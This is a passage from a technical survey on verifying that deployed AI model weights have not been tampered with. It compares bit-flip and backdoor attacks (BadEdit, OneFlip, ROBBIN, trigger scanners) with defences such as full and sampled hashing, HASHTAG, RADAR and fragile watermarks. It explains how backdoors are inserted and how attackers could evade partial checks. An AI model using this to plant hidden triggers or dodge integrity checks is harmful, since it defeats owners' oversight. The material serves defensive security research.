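The owner cannot rely on watching a short list of dangerous bits. Wang and colleagues protected the 100 most critical bits their search had identified, and the Flip-Agent attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model. A check meant to detect all of these attacks must cover every weight and detect even a single changed bit.

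### Making flips less harmful

Hardening a model means changing it so that flips do less damage. One method is to clip each weight to its layer's original range before use. This would limit the damage from an exponent flip that turns 0.02 into 1,311, but it does nothing against SBFA, which keeps the altered weights within that range. Yan and colleagues tried clipping against BitHydra on three models, and the responses to between 79% and 100% of prompts still ran to the length limit. They also fine-tuned the models to move the critical bits, which left that share between 81% and 94%.

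Protecting the final layer helped somewhat against TFL. Guo and colleagues needed 17 flips instead of three to attack an 8-bit Qwen3-8B, but in BF16 the number rose only from four to five.

Rotation works on the activations that a faulty weight multiplies. Suppose a layer computes *Wx* from weights *W* and activations *x*. For any rotation matrix *Q*,

*Wx* = (*WQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*x*),

so the owner can store *WQ* and rotate the activations before each multiplication without changing the result in exact arithmetic. If a flip changes one weight by δ, the corresponding output changes by δ times the activation that the weight multiplies. Language models often have a few activations much larger than the rest, and the weights that multiply them are the best targets. A suitable rotation spreads a large activation over many positions. With four positions, it can turn (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50),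 which halves the worst error. With 4,096 positions, the largest activation falls from 100 to about 1.6.

Rotation removes the attacker's best targets, but it keeps the sum of the squared activations constant, so for a given δ the mean squared error from a randomly placed flip stays the same. It also does not shrink δ, which can still be enormous after an exponent flip in a floating-point model. An attacker who copies the rotated weights can repeat the search on them.

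None of these methods alerts the owner that somebody has altered the weights, even though a flip may mean an attacker can reach the terminal's memory. Hardening may delay discovery, because a model that tolerates a flip keeps working, and a sudden collapse is the one symptom that staff would be sure to notice.

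## How a backdoor is written into the weights

An attacker who wants a hidden trigger rather than general damage can train the model further on poisoned examples, calculate an edit to a few of its matrices, or flip chosen bits. Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The number of stored weights the attacker changes also matters for attestation, and it ranges from nearly all of them to one.

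### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that someone hired to train an image classifier can deliver one that performs as well as the best honest ones on the customer's own validation images but misbehaves on inputs the trainer has chosen.

The same method works on language models. The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples, changes their answers, and trains as usual. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and since nearly every weight has some gradient, nearly all of them end up a little different.

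In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on sentences into which they had inserted the meaningless word "tq" and which they had labelled as negative in tone. With only 15 sentences, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. With 67,349, it succeeded 99% of the time, but the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5% to 31.6%. A more careful attacker could probably limit that damage by mixing in ordinary text of many kinds.

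Neighbouring BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so when the weights are stored, rounding erases any change smaller than half that. The number of stored weights that differ from the originals may therefore be well below 1.5 billion, although a working backdoor must change some of them.

Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a typical LoRA rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The attacker can merge the result into the weights or leave it in a separate adapter file. If it is in a separate file, the original weights still match the reference, so attestation has to cover adapters as well.

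### Editing a few matrices

BadEdit needs far less data because it calculates the change to the weights directly, using a technique developed for correcting facts in a model. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming activations into a list of numbers called a key, and the second, *W*, turns the key *k* into a value *v* = *Wk*. Li, Li and colleagues give the example of a key that represents "the CEO of Apple" and a value that leads the model to "Tim Cook".

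To make one key produce a new value *v*′, an editor can add

Δ = (*v*′ − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

to the matrix. Then (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*′, as intended. For any other key *q*, the output changes in proportion to *k*ᵀ*q*, which is zero if the two keys are perpendicular. Text whose keys are unlike the edited one is therefore almost unaffected.

A backdoor is harder to insert than a fact, because the same trigger word produces a different key in every sentence. BadEdit therefore starts with 15 sentences and makes a copy of each with the trigger added and the answer changed. It records the key at the trigger's position in each copy and searches for the value that makes the attacker's answer most likely. The edit is then

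Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹,

where *K* holds the recorded keys, *R* holds the gaps between the wanted and current values, and *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. *C* keeps the edit small in the directions that ordinary text uses. A second term of the same form, calculated from the 15 clean sentences, helps the model keep answering those correctly.

The attack took two minutes on GPT2-XL and just over six on GPT-J, which has six billion weights. Without examples in the prompt, it succeeded on 100% of triggered sentences in the sentiment task on both models, and on at least 96% in three other tasks. Li, Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered models on the whole clean training set for the sentiment task. The backdoor still worked 100% of the time on GPT2-XL and 89% of the time on GPT-J.

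Accuracy on clean sentences hardly changed. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT2-XL scored 86.12% before the attack and 86.08% after it. The zero-shot result is weak evidence because the unaltered model scored only 57.8% on a choice between two answers, not much better than guessing.

BadEdit changes one matrix in each of three layers, which amounts to about 31 million weights (2% of the total) in GPT2-XL and 200 million (3%) in GPT-J. Guarding only those three layers would not be enough, because the attack worked almost equally well in layers 15 to 35 of GPT2-XL.

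### Flipping chosen bits

*TBT* (2019) introduced the first attack that installed a backdoor in an already deployed network by flipping bits. The attack needed 84 flips in a small image classifier. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneFlip, which needed one flip. In tests on image classifiers with 32-bit weights, OneFlip succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images on average and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 0.06%.

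OneFlip, an attack by Li, Meng and colleagues, looks for a positive weight whose exponent starts with 0 and has exactly one other 0. A weight of 0.1 qualifies, since its exponent field is 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the second 0 changes the field to 127, which raises the weight to 1.6. The attack then searches for a trigger, a faint image pattern that greatly increases the activation this weight multiplies. Suppose the weight contributes to the score for "stop sign" and the activation is normally 0.2. The flip then adds 0.3 to the score, which rarely changes the answer, but it adds 15 when the trigger raises the activation to 10.

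Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ROBBIN* that hammering a page of real memory to flip the chosen bit also flips others. They repeated OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules with VGG-16, an image classifier that normally scores 93%. Its accuracy fell to between 53% and 75%, and the attack's success rate fell to between 70% and 86%. They gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same place, which may have put OneFlip at a disadvantage, but the damage to ordinary accuracy does not depend on the trigger.

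ROBBIN uses the unwanted flips. The attacker first maps which bits flip on each page of the target's memory, then tries placing different parts of the model on different pages, keeping a placement if the resulting flips together strengthen the backdoor and leave accuracy above a set limit. On real hardware, the attack had success rates of about 90% on all three modules. An 8-bit ResNet-20, with about 270,000 weights, needed 70 to 86 flips.

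The flips account for only part of the attack's success rate. In Roy and colleagues' test on one module, a trigger patch covering a tenth of the image fooled the unaltered 8-bit ResNet-20 in 62% of cases. The flips raised that to 95%, but they also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 91% to about 86%, which a careful owner could notice.

| Method | Model | Stored weights changed | Attack success rate |
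|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning | GPT2-XL | Up to 1.5 billion | 99% |
| BadEdit | GPT2-XL | 31 million (2%) | 100% |
| ROBBIN | ResNet-20, INT8 | At most 86 (0.03%) | About 90% |
| OneFlip | Several image classifiers, FP32 | 1 | 99.6% on average |

### From image classifiers to language models

The OneFlip and ROBBIN results are for image classifiers, and Roy and colleagues leave language models to future work. The OneFlip tests included a vision transformer, so the transformer design alone does not prevent a one-bit backdoor. But a backdoor in a language model usually has to produce a whole wrong answer rather than the single wrong label needed in a classifier.

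The most similar attacks on text models change more weights. Lou, Liu and Feng (2023) attacked three text classifiers in *TrojText*. Their trigger was a sentence structure rather than a word, so a reader would see nothing odd. They altered only the weights with the largest gradients, then undid the smallest changes to reduce the number of bit flips an attacker would need. BERT, one of the three classifiers, then put 98.35% of news sentences with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category.

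The Flip-Agent attack described earlier installed a backdoor in text-generating shopping agents with 50 bit flips. *FlipVLA* (2026) extends bit-flip backdoors to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. When a chosen object was in view, the two models tested failed their tasks 90% to 100% of the time. Without the object, their success rates fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

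These results weaken TrustSeed's distinction between backdoor attackers, who fine-tune the model, and bit-flip attackers, because a few bit flips can also install a backdoor. Alsharkawy and colleagues expect backdoors to be easier to detect than random flips because fine-tuning changes so many weights. But an attacker who installs a backdoor with a few flips needs less access than one who fine-tunes the model, and leaves a much smaller trace.

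The broadest comparison of attacks on language models is *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that runs the same tests on many attacks, including poisoned data, poisoned weights, steering of activations, and attacks on a model's step-by-step reasoning. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews the benchmark, backdoors are generally feasible and larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them. Some of these attacks leave the stored weights unchanged, so even a perfect check of the weights would miss them. An attacker can add numbers to the activations while the model runs, or plant misleading examples in the prompt.

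### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test measures behaviour only on the inputs it contains, so the attacker picks a trigger that is unlikely to be among them. If the trigger "tq" appears by chance in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

The loss of accuracy on clean inputs is too small to reveal the backdoor. BadEdit lowered GPT2-XL's score by 0.04 percentage points in the test with worked examples. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves such a score by about one percentage point.

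Guessing a five-token trigger exactly is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² such sequences. But real backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained several models to give a fixed hostile reply to a five-token trigger. In the smallest, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three of the five. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes backdoored models that also responded to different words from those the attacker had used. This makes accidental discovery somewhat more likely, but an owner still can't count on it.

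### A backdoor in the reference model

Suppose the company downloads an open-weight model in March, stores a copy as its reference in April, and installs it on 500 terminals. In June a repair contractor uses BadEdit on one of them. That terminal's weights now differ from the reference, so a check that covers the edited matrices will detect the change, even if the company doesn't know the trigger or that the change is a backdoor.

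Now suppose somebody had put the same backdoor in the model before March. The reference and all 500 terminals would contain it. Every comparison would succeed, because attestation checks only whether two sets of weights are equal. More frequent rounds or a more sensitive check would not detect the backdoor.

The problem can return with each update. If the company fine-tunes its model in September on data that an attacker has poisoned, the new reference will contain the backdoor too. The attacker may not need much access, since Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues showing that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. The company also can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor from the reference, because BadEdit's backdoors mostly survived it.

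### Scanners for open-weight models

The owner can, however, examine the reference before installing it anywhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this, which needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned training examples, and the scanner exploits this. It gives the model only the formatting text that normally precedes a user's message, then generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Some of these reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output much more predictable and very different from the usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others, so that the rest of the prompt has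 little connection to the trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five. The scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

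In the test, 12% of models with a fixed-output backdoor passed the scan. For a model similar to those tested, a clean scan therefore reduces the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of about eight. The reduction could be much smaller for other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect and recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

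Triggers without fixed wording are particularly hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea of finding triggers by sampling, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but a scanner cannot reconstruct a trigger from samples that don't contain it.

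*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. The scan ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than 400 million weights each. An attacker who knows how the scan works can mislead it. When Khilar trained eight models to evade it, another token got the highest score overall, although the trigger still ranked first in some part of each model.

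Other detectors can raise an alarm only once somebody has used the trigger, and they have to run on every terminal all the time. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's replies with its normal ones and reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms on one backdoored model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also detects triggered inputs, including on a model trained to hide its backdoor from methods that examine activations.

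Scanning the reference takes less work, because the company does it only once per version. Attestation then shows which terminals the result applies to. Scanning a terminal's stored file would miss a backdoor like ROBBIN's, which exists only in memory.

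## Hashing the weights, in full or in part

The simplest check is for the TEE to hash every weight in the terminal's working memory. It has to use the copy in memory because a bit flip there leaves the file in storage intact.

### A full pass over memory

The TEE feeds the verifier's nonce and then all the weights into a hash function such as SHA-256, reading the weights a few kilobytes at a time. It signs the resulting 32-byte digest, and the verifier compares the digest with its own hash of the same nonce and the reference weights.

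SHA-256 takes its input 64 bytes at a time and carries only 32 bytes from each step to the next, so even a TEE with tens of kilobytes of memory can hash a 4 GB model.

The device must hash the nonce before the weights. Otherwise, it could save the 32-byte hash state it held after the last weight and later finish the calculation for any nonce without reading the weights again. However, this order forces the verifier to hash its whole reference model again for each new nonce. If the company trusts the TEE's code to read the weights afresh every time, it can leave the nonce out of the hash and have the TEE sign it together with the digest. The verifier then only has to compare the digest with a stored value.

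Changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest. Two different models could share a digest, but the chance that a given alteration leaves the digest unchanged is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, however small the alteration is and whether or not it affects the model's answers. To hide a backdoor, an attacker would have to keep adjusting other weights until the digest matched, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The check needs no threshold, and unaltered weights never cause a false alarm.

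### What a full pass costs

A processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash very roughly 1 GB per second, so a 4 GB model takes about four seconds. Without those instructions it might take 20 seconds.

Generating one token with an ordinary model is usually much faster than hashing its weights, even though it also requires reading nearly all of them. Many arithmetic units can work on the token at once, but each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous step, and hashing 4 GB takes 62.5 million steps. Alsharkawy and colleagues found that full hashing was 7 to 127 times slower than their own check, which runs the model once.

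A device usually hashes its memory in one uninterrupted procedure, because otherwise an attacker could restore the original weights just before the TEE reads them and alter them again afterwards. But a terminal may be serving a customer at the time, and some battery-powered devices cannot finish the procedure at all. In *ITERATOR* (2025), Sponziello and colleagues introduced a protocol for such devices that allows interruptions. It divides the memory into parts and looks each one up in a Cuckoo filter, a compact table that records which parts belong to the clean memory. Such filters occasionally accept an item that does not belong, so an altered part may pass the check.

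An attacker with write access can also restore the original weights before an attestation round begins. In *ERASMUS*, Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik point out that on-demand attestation misses malware that arrives and leaves between two rounds. They propose that the device measure itself without waiting for a request. Bit flips are easier to catch because they normally stay in memory until a restart.

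### PReFeR and keys from the hardware

The digest is useful only if the verifier knows which device produced it. *PReFeR* (Mondal, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) presents an attestation protocol built around physically related functions, which let a device derive a key from its own circuits. Alsharkawy and colleagues describe a protocol in which the verifier names a part of memory and the device returns a hash of it. They extended the request to the whole memory to get their figures for full hashing.

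The idea comes from physically unclonable functions, or PUFs. A PUF is a circuit whose response to an input depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so two chips of the same design respond differently. The device can produce its key when needed instead of storing it where an attacker could copy it. But with an ordinary PUF, the verifier needs recorded responses or a model of the circuit.

Physically related functions avoid this by giving two devices circuits with similar responses. *A Novel Forward-Secure Key Establishment Protocol from Physically Related Functions* (Kuppusamy et al., 2025) describes how two such devices agree on a key. One device masks the key with its response and sends the result. The other removes the mask with its own, slightly different response and repairs the remaining errors with an error-correcting code.

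Suppose the key is the single bit 1, which the first device encodes as 111, and that its response is 010. It sends

111 ⊕ 010 = 101.

The second device's response is 011, which differs in one place. The device computes 101 ⊕ 011 = 110 and recovers the 1 by taking the majority. A real protocol uses longer keys and better codes. *DPReF* (2025), a later protocol from Alsharkawy's group, produces a 128-bit key without a central party.

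A device can also mix the physical responses into the hash. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (2023) describes a device that hashes the first piece of memory with a PUF response, then feeds that response back into the PUF to get the response for the next piece. The device returns only the final hash. The verifier has a clean copy of the memory and a model of the PUF, so it can compute the same value.

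A physical key proves which device responded, but not that the device hashed the weights it is using. An attacker who could query the PUF and read a clean copy of the model could produce a correct response. The NEUROPULS scheme is meant to work without secure hardware, and such protocols often rely on a time limit to stop an attacker from moving memory around during the hash. A time limit is a weak defence for a large model, because fast storage can supply a clean copy about as quickly as one core can hash it. On a shop terminal, only the TEE should have access to the PUF.

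### Tying the reference to a release

The company also needs to know that its reference model is the one the publisher released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, supports model signing through Sigstore, a system for signing software. The publisher hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check the files against the signature.

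Sharif (2026) notes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that this protects the files at rest. Sharif proposes a longer chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and the deployed model to each answer. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and is not a standard. The version of 31 March 2026 expired on 2 October 2026.

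The draft hashes all the weights of a small model in a fixed order, and uses a hash tree (Merkle tree) for a large one. To build the tree, the publisher hashes each layer separately, then hashes the digests together in pairs, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains, so that a signature on the root covers every layer.

A hash tree requires about as much hashing as a single digest, but several cores can work on different layers at once. It also lets the verifier find an altered layer by following the mismatched digests down from the root. To prove that one layer out of 96 belongs to the signed release, a device needs to supply only seven other digests, or 224 bytes.

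Converting a model changes its digest completely. Quantising it from 16 bits to 4 rewrites every weight, and storing the same numbers in another file format changes the bytes around them. The program that loads the model may also rearrange the weights to suit the processor, and then the copy in memory no longer matches the file. The company therefore needs a reference digest for the exact arrangement in memory on each type of terminal. For a quantised model, that digest must cover the step sizes, because changing one step size alters every weight in its group.

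Sharif's draft gives a quantised model its own signed record. The record links the digests of the original and quantised weights, identifies the conversion tool, and lists the largest and mean squared rounding errors for each layer. A verifier can reject a layer whose errors are unusually large, which would catch crude tampering. But Sharif also cites attacks, with a success rate of 88.7%, in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. If the attacker has prepared the original weights so that ordinary rounding produces the backdoor, the rounding errors will look normal.

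The draft also has a deployed model sign each answer together with the digest of its weights. The draft does not require the device to rehash the weights before each answer, so the digest may be out of date after a bit flip.

### Checking a random sample

To save time, the TEE can divide the weights into blocks and hash only a random selection in each round. Suppose there are *N* blocks, the attacker has altered *t* of them, and the TEE checks *k*. There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to choose *k* blocks from *N*, and C(*N* − *t*, *k*) of them avoid every altered block. If all selections are equally likely, the evasion probability for one round is

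C(*N* − *t*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*).

With one altered block, this simplifies to 1 − *k*/*N*. If the TEE checks 1% of the blocks each round, it misses the altered block with probability 0.99 in one round and 0.99^*R* over *R* independent rounds. The probability of missing it falls below one half after 69 rounds and below 1% after 459, which take 19 days if rounds are hourly and 15 months if they are daily.

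Sampling divides the work into short pieces, but it doesn't reduce the total work in this case. In 459 rounds the TEE hashes the equivalent of 4.59 whole models, while a single full pass would have found the change with certainty.

The TEE can do better by keeping track of the blocks it has checked. If it goes through all the model's blocks in a secret random order, 1% at a time, it covers the whole model in 100 rounds. It then finds any lasting change within about 200 rounds, even if the attacker alters a block just after the TEE has checked it. The order has to stay secret because an attacker with write access could otherwise restore each block just before the TEE checks it.

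A 4 GB model has about a million blocks of 4 KB. The table shows how the odds of detection rise with the number of altered blocks if the TEE checks a fresh random 1% of the blocks in every round.

| Altered blocks | Chance of evading one round | Rounds for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 459 |
| 4 | 96% | 115 |
| 50 | 61% | 10 |
| 20,000 (2%) | About 10⁻⁸⁸ | 1 |

The third row corresponds to the 50 flips that Xu and colleagues used in SilentStriker, assuming each falls in a different block. The last row is similar in scale to BadEdit's changes to GPT2-XL. A sample of 228 blocks, less than 1 MB, would detect an edit that large 99% of the time, so checking even 1% is more than necessary.

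Alsharkawy and colleagues reject partial hashing because the chance of selecting an altered part is "extremely low". The objection is fair for a single flipped bit, but it doesn't apply to the BadEdit backdoor, which they also tested.

The blocks need to be small. BadEdit's changes lie in only three of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. If the TEE checked one whole layer per round, it would miss the edit with probability 45/48, or 94%, even though it would hash about twice as much data as in the table.

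### HASHTAG: hashing the most sensitive layers

Instead of choosing at random, the owner can check the weights that an attacker is most likely to flip. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, do this for whole layers. They estimate how much the model's loss would change if a weight's sign flipped, which gives each weight a sensitivity proportional to

(weight × gradient)².

A layer's score is the average sensitivity of its five most sensitive weights. The score uses five weights because the attack studied rarely flipped more than about five bits in the same layer. While the model is running, the device hashes only the layers with the highest scores.

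For speed, they use the Pearson hash, which produces a single byte. It needs a table *T* that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. For each 8-bit weight *x*, the hash changes from *h* to

*T*[*h* ⊕ *x*].

If one weight changes, the XOR gives a different number, and since no two entries in the table are equal, the lookup also gives a different result. All later weights are unchanged, so the difference lasts until the end. HASHTAG therefore detects any change to a single weight in a hashed layer.

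If two or more weights change, the last one can cancel the difference, with probability 1 in 256. Repeating the check doesn't help, because the same weights always give the same hash. The owner can lower the risk by changing the order in which the device reads the weights, or by using a two-byte hash, which cuts the probability to 1 in 65,536.

The reading order also has to be secret, whereas SHA-256 needs no such secret. Anyone who knew the order and the table could easily calculate the value of one extra weight that would restore the original hash.

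Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six 8-bit image classifiers 50 times each. They detected every attack by hashing between one and five layers, with no false alarms. MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers, needed all five, since hashing three detected only 96.2% of the attacks on it. On a Jetson TX2 board, hashing took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time the graphics processor needed to run the model.

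The check would take longer for a language model, because a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 218 million weights, several times as many as all of AlexNet, one of the classifiers in the test.

### RADAR: a small checksum for every group

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) covers every layer but keeps only two bits of checksum for each group of weights. The checksum is designed to detect flips in the top bit of an 8-bit weight, because the standard bit-flip attack nearly always flipped that bit in tests. The top bit accounted for all 1,000 flips on the image classifier ResNet-20 and 913 of 1,000 on ResNet-18.

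The device adds up the weights in a group to get *M*, then stores whether ⌊*M*/128⌋ and ⌊*M*/256⌋ are each odd or even, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Flipping a top bit changes a weight by 128, so ⌊*M*/128⌋ changes by exactly one. For example, if *M* is 300, ⌊300/128⌋ = 2, which is even. Flipping the top bit of a weight of 5 turns it into −123 and lowers *M* to 172, and ⌊172/128⌋ = 1, which is odd.

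Two flips that both raise or both lower the sum change the second bit but not the first. If one raises the sum by 128 and the other lowers it by 128, they cancel and the checksum stays the same. To make this cancellation hard to arrange, the device uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. It also builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, at a secret spacing.

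Smaller changes often escape detection. Flipping the second-highest bit changes *M* by 64, which takes it across a multiple of 128 only about half the time. For the lowest bit, the chance is 1 in 128. If an attacker flipped a single bit at a random position, RADAR would detect it only about a quarter of the time. As with HASHTAG, a change that escapes once will keep escaping until the owner changes the secrets.

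Li, Rakin and colleagues argue that lower bits are less useful to an attacker. On ResNet-20, an attack limited to the second-highest bit needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as ten flips of the top bit. They propose a third checksum bit to detect such attacks.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar compared the two methods on ResNet-18, using the published figures for RADAR.

| | HASHTAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
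| Coverage | 7 of 21 layers | Every layer, in groups of 512 weights |
| Flips detected | 100% | 96.2% |
| Protected storage | 1.8 KB | 5.6 KB |
| Added running time | 0.01% | 1.83% |

The comparison of running times is misleading because each percentage is relative to the time the model takes without the check, which was 20.9 seconds on the processor used for HASHTAG and 3.3 seconds in the simulation used for RADAR. The check itself took about 2 milliseconds for HASHTAG and 60 milliseconds for RADAR. HASHTAG is still much faster, but it reads only a third of the layers.

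RADAR's storage would grow with the model's size. Eight billion weights in groups of 512 would need about 3.9 MB, which would fit in a TrustZone TEE but take up a large part of its memory.

### Backdoors outside the protected layers

Alsharkawy and colleagues object that an attacker can evade HASHTAG by fine-tuning only the weights it doesn't protect. They don't report testing this, but the argument is sound because a hash of layer 2 doesn't depend on the weights in layer 20. BadEdit works in many layers, so an attacker would have plenty to choose from.

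The same objection applies to bit flips. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the device hashes, yet they tested HASHTAG against an attack that was not designed to avoid those layers. Avoiding them may not be difficult on a language model, because Guo and colleagues found that single flips outside the most vulnerable matrix can ruin the model.

RADAR protects every layer. An edit as large as BadEdit's would almost certainly change some of RADAR's checksums, although Li, Rakin and colleagues tested only bit flips. A backdoor made from a few flips in lower bits would be more likely to go undetected. RADAR would miss all four flips of the bit worth 32, each in a different group, about 32% of the time.

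Javaheripi and Koushanfar recognise that hashing every layer would also close the gap in HASHTAG. The tables and hashes for a 32-layer model would take up only about 8 KB, but the device would have to read every weight, which HASHTAG was designed to avoid.

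## Watermarks that tampering should break

Unlike a hash check, which compares the weights with a digest kept outside the model, a watermark puts the value to check inside the model. Before delivery, the owner adjusts the weights slightly so that a secret calculation produces a chosen signature, usually a few dozen bits long. Repeating the calculation later shows whether the signature is still readable.

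How much tampering this reveals depends on how the calculation turns numbers into bits. Suppose it multiplies every weight in a group by a secret number, adds up the results and gets 1.832. It could produce a 1 whenever the sum is positive. Or it could multiply the sum by 1,000, round down, and produce a 1 whenever the result is odd. If an attacker changes a weight and the sum becomes 1.835, the first method still produces a 1, but the second method's bit changes from 0 to 1 because 1,832 is even and 1,835 is odd.

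### Robust and fragile watermarks

Reading the sign gives a robust watermark, which survives changes to the model. Owners usually use robust watermarks to prove that a stolen model is theirs, even if the thief has fine-tuned or compressed it. *Delving in the loss landscape to embed robust watermarks into neural networks*, by Tartaglione, Grangetto and colleagues, covers watermarks of this kind. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) covers thieves who forge a signature or overwrite the original with their own.

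A watermark read from the last digit of the weights is fragile, meaning it breaks when somebody changes them. MPAI, a standards body, lists tamper detection among its uses for watermarks. The owner has a fragile watermark inserted before distributing the model, and can later detect changes to a copy and perhaps locate them.

*Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, describes a compromise, a watermark meant to distinguish accidental changes from malicious ones. It could help an owner whose customers compress the model themselves. The company with the shop terminals knows exactly which weights each terminal should have, so it gains nothing by tolerating small changes, and a small change may be a backdoor.

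### DeepAttest

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) was the first to use a watermark to attest a neural network on a device. It is designed for hardware makers who want only approved models to run on their devices. Each device has its own signature, called a fingerprint, and the TEE blocks any model that doesn't carry it.

They hide the fingerprint in the weights of selected layers. For each position in a layer's input, they average the weights that connect it to all the layer's outputs. This gives a short list of numbers, *w*. They then fine-tune the model to reduce

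usual loss + γ × mean squared error of (*f* − *Xw*),

where *X* is a secret random matrix and γ sets how strongly the fingerprint counts. The target *f* is a sum of secret perpendicular vectors, each with a plus sign for a 1 or a minus sign for a 0. To read a bit, the TEE measures how far *Xw* points along the matching vector. The reading should be close to +1 or −1, and Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85. Their fingerprints had 31 bits, and one wrong bit was enough to stop the model.

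That rule sounds strict, but the averaging makes the fingerprint robust. In a layer with *H* outputs, changing one weight by δ changes a reading by

(δ / *H*) × *g*,

where *g* is a secret random number, typically about 1 in size. Take the earlier example of a bit flip that turned an 8-bit weight from 0.02 into −0.48. With 512 outputs, it would shift a reading by about 0.001. A bit of the fingerprint needs a shift of at least 0.15 if the training has hit its target exactly, so even where *g* is 2 the weight would have to change by nearly 40. An exponent flip in a 32-bit weight could do that, but most other flips could not.

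Averaging also allows two changes to cancel. If an attacker adds 0.5 to one weight and subtracts 0.5 from another that shares its input, *w* is unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret matrix, but must know which stored weights share an input. Chen and colleagues hide this information by shuffling the weights in memory, but an attacker in full control of the normal world could probably learn the order from the program that runs the model.

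The fingerprint covers only about 10% of the weights, the gap Alsharkawy and colleagues criticised. Chen and colleagues calculated the chance of catching an attacker who overwrites random pieces of memory without knowing where the marked weights are. With 10% of the memory marked, an attacker who overwrites more than 4% of it goes undetected at most 10% of the time. But an attacker who changes a single small block has about a 90% chance of missing the marked weights.

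Chen and colleagues tested four image classifiers, the largest of them 277 MB. Marking changed the classifiers' accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Adding even small amounts of random noise to part of a marked layer produced errors in the fingerprint. They did not test a single flipped bit, which is much harder to detect than noise that changes a sizeable share of a layer. Checking once per 100 images added an average delay of 7.2% on a processor with Intel's SGX and 4.4% on a simulated graphics card with a TEE. The experiments don't show how the method would work on a model that generates text.

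### NeuNAC and other fragile marks

*NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) presents a fragile watermark for networks in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars and surveillance equipment.

According to *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024), NeuNAC divides the weights into groups and hides bits in the coefficients of a Karhunen-Loève transform. This transform replaces the weights in a group with an equal number of coefficients, each a different weighted sum of all the weights in the group, so changing any weight changes many coefficients. Only someone with the secret key can calculate the coefficients. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) says that NeuNAC doesn't harm the network's performance, but that the checker needs access to the weights. In attestation by the owner, the TEE has that access.

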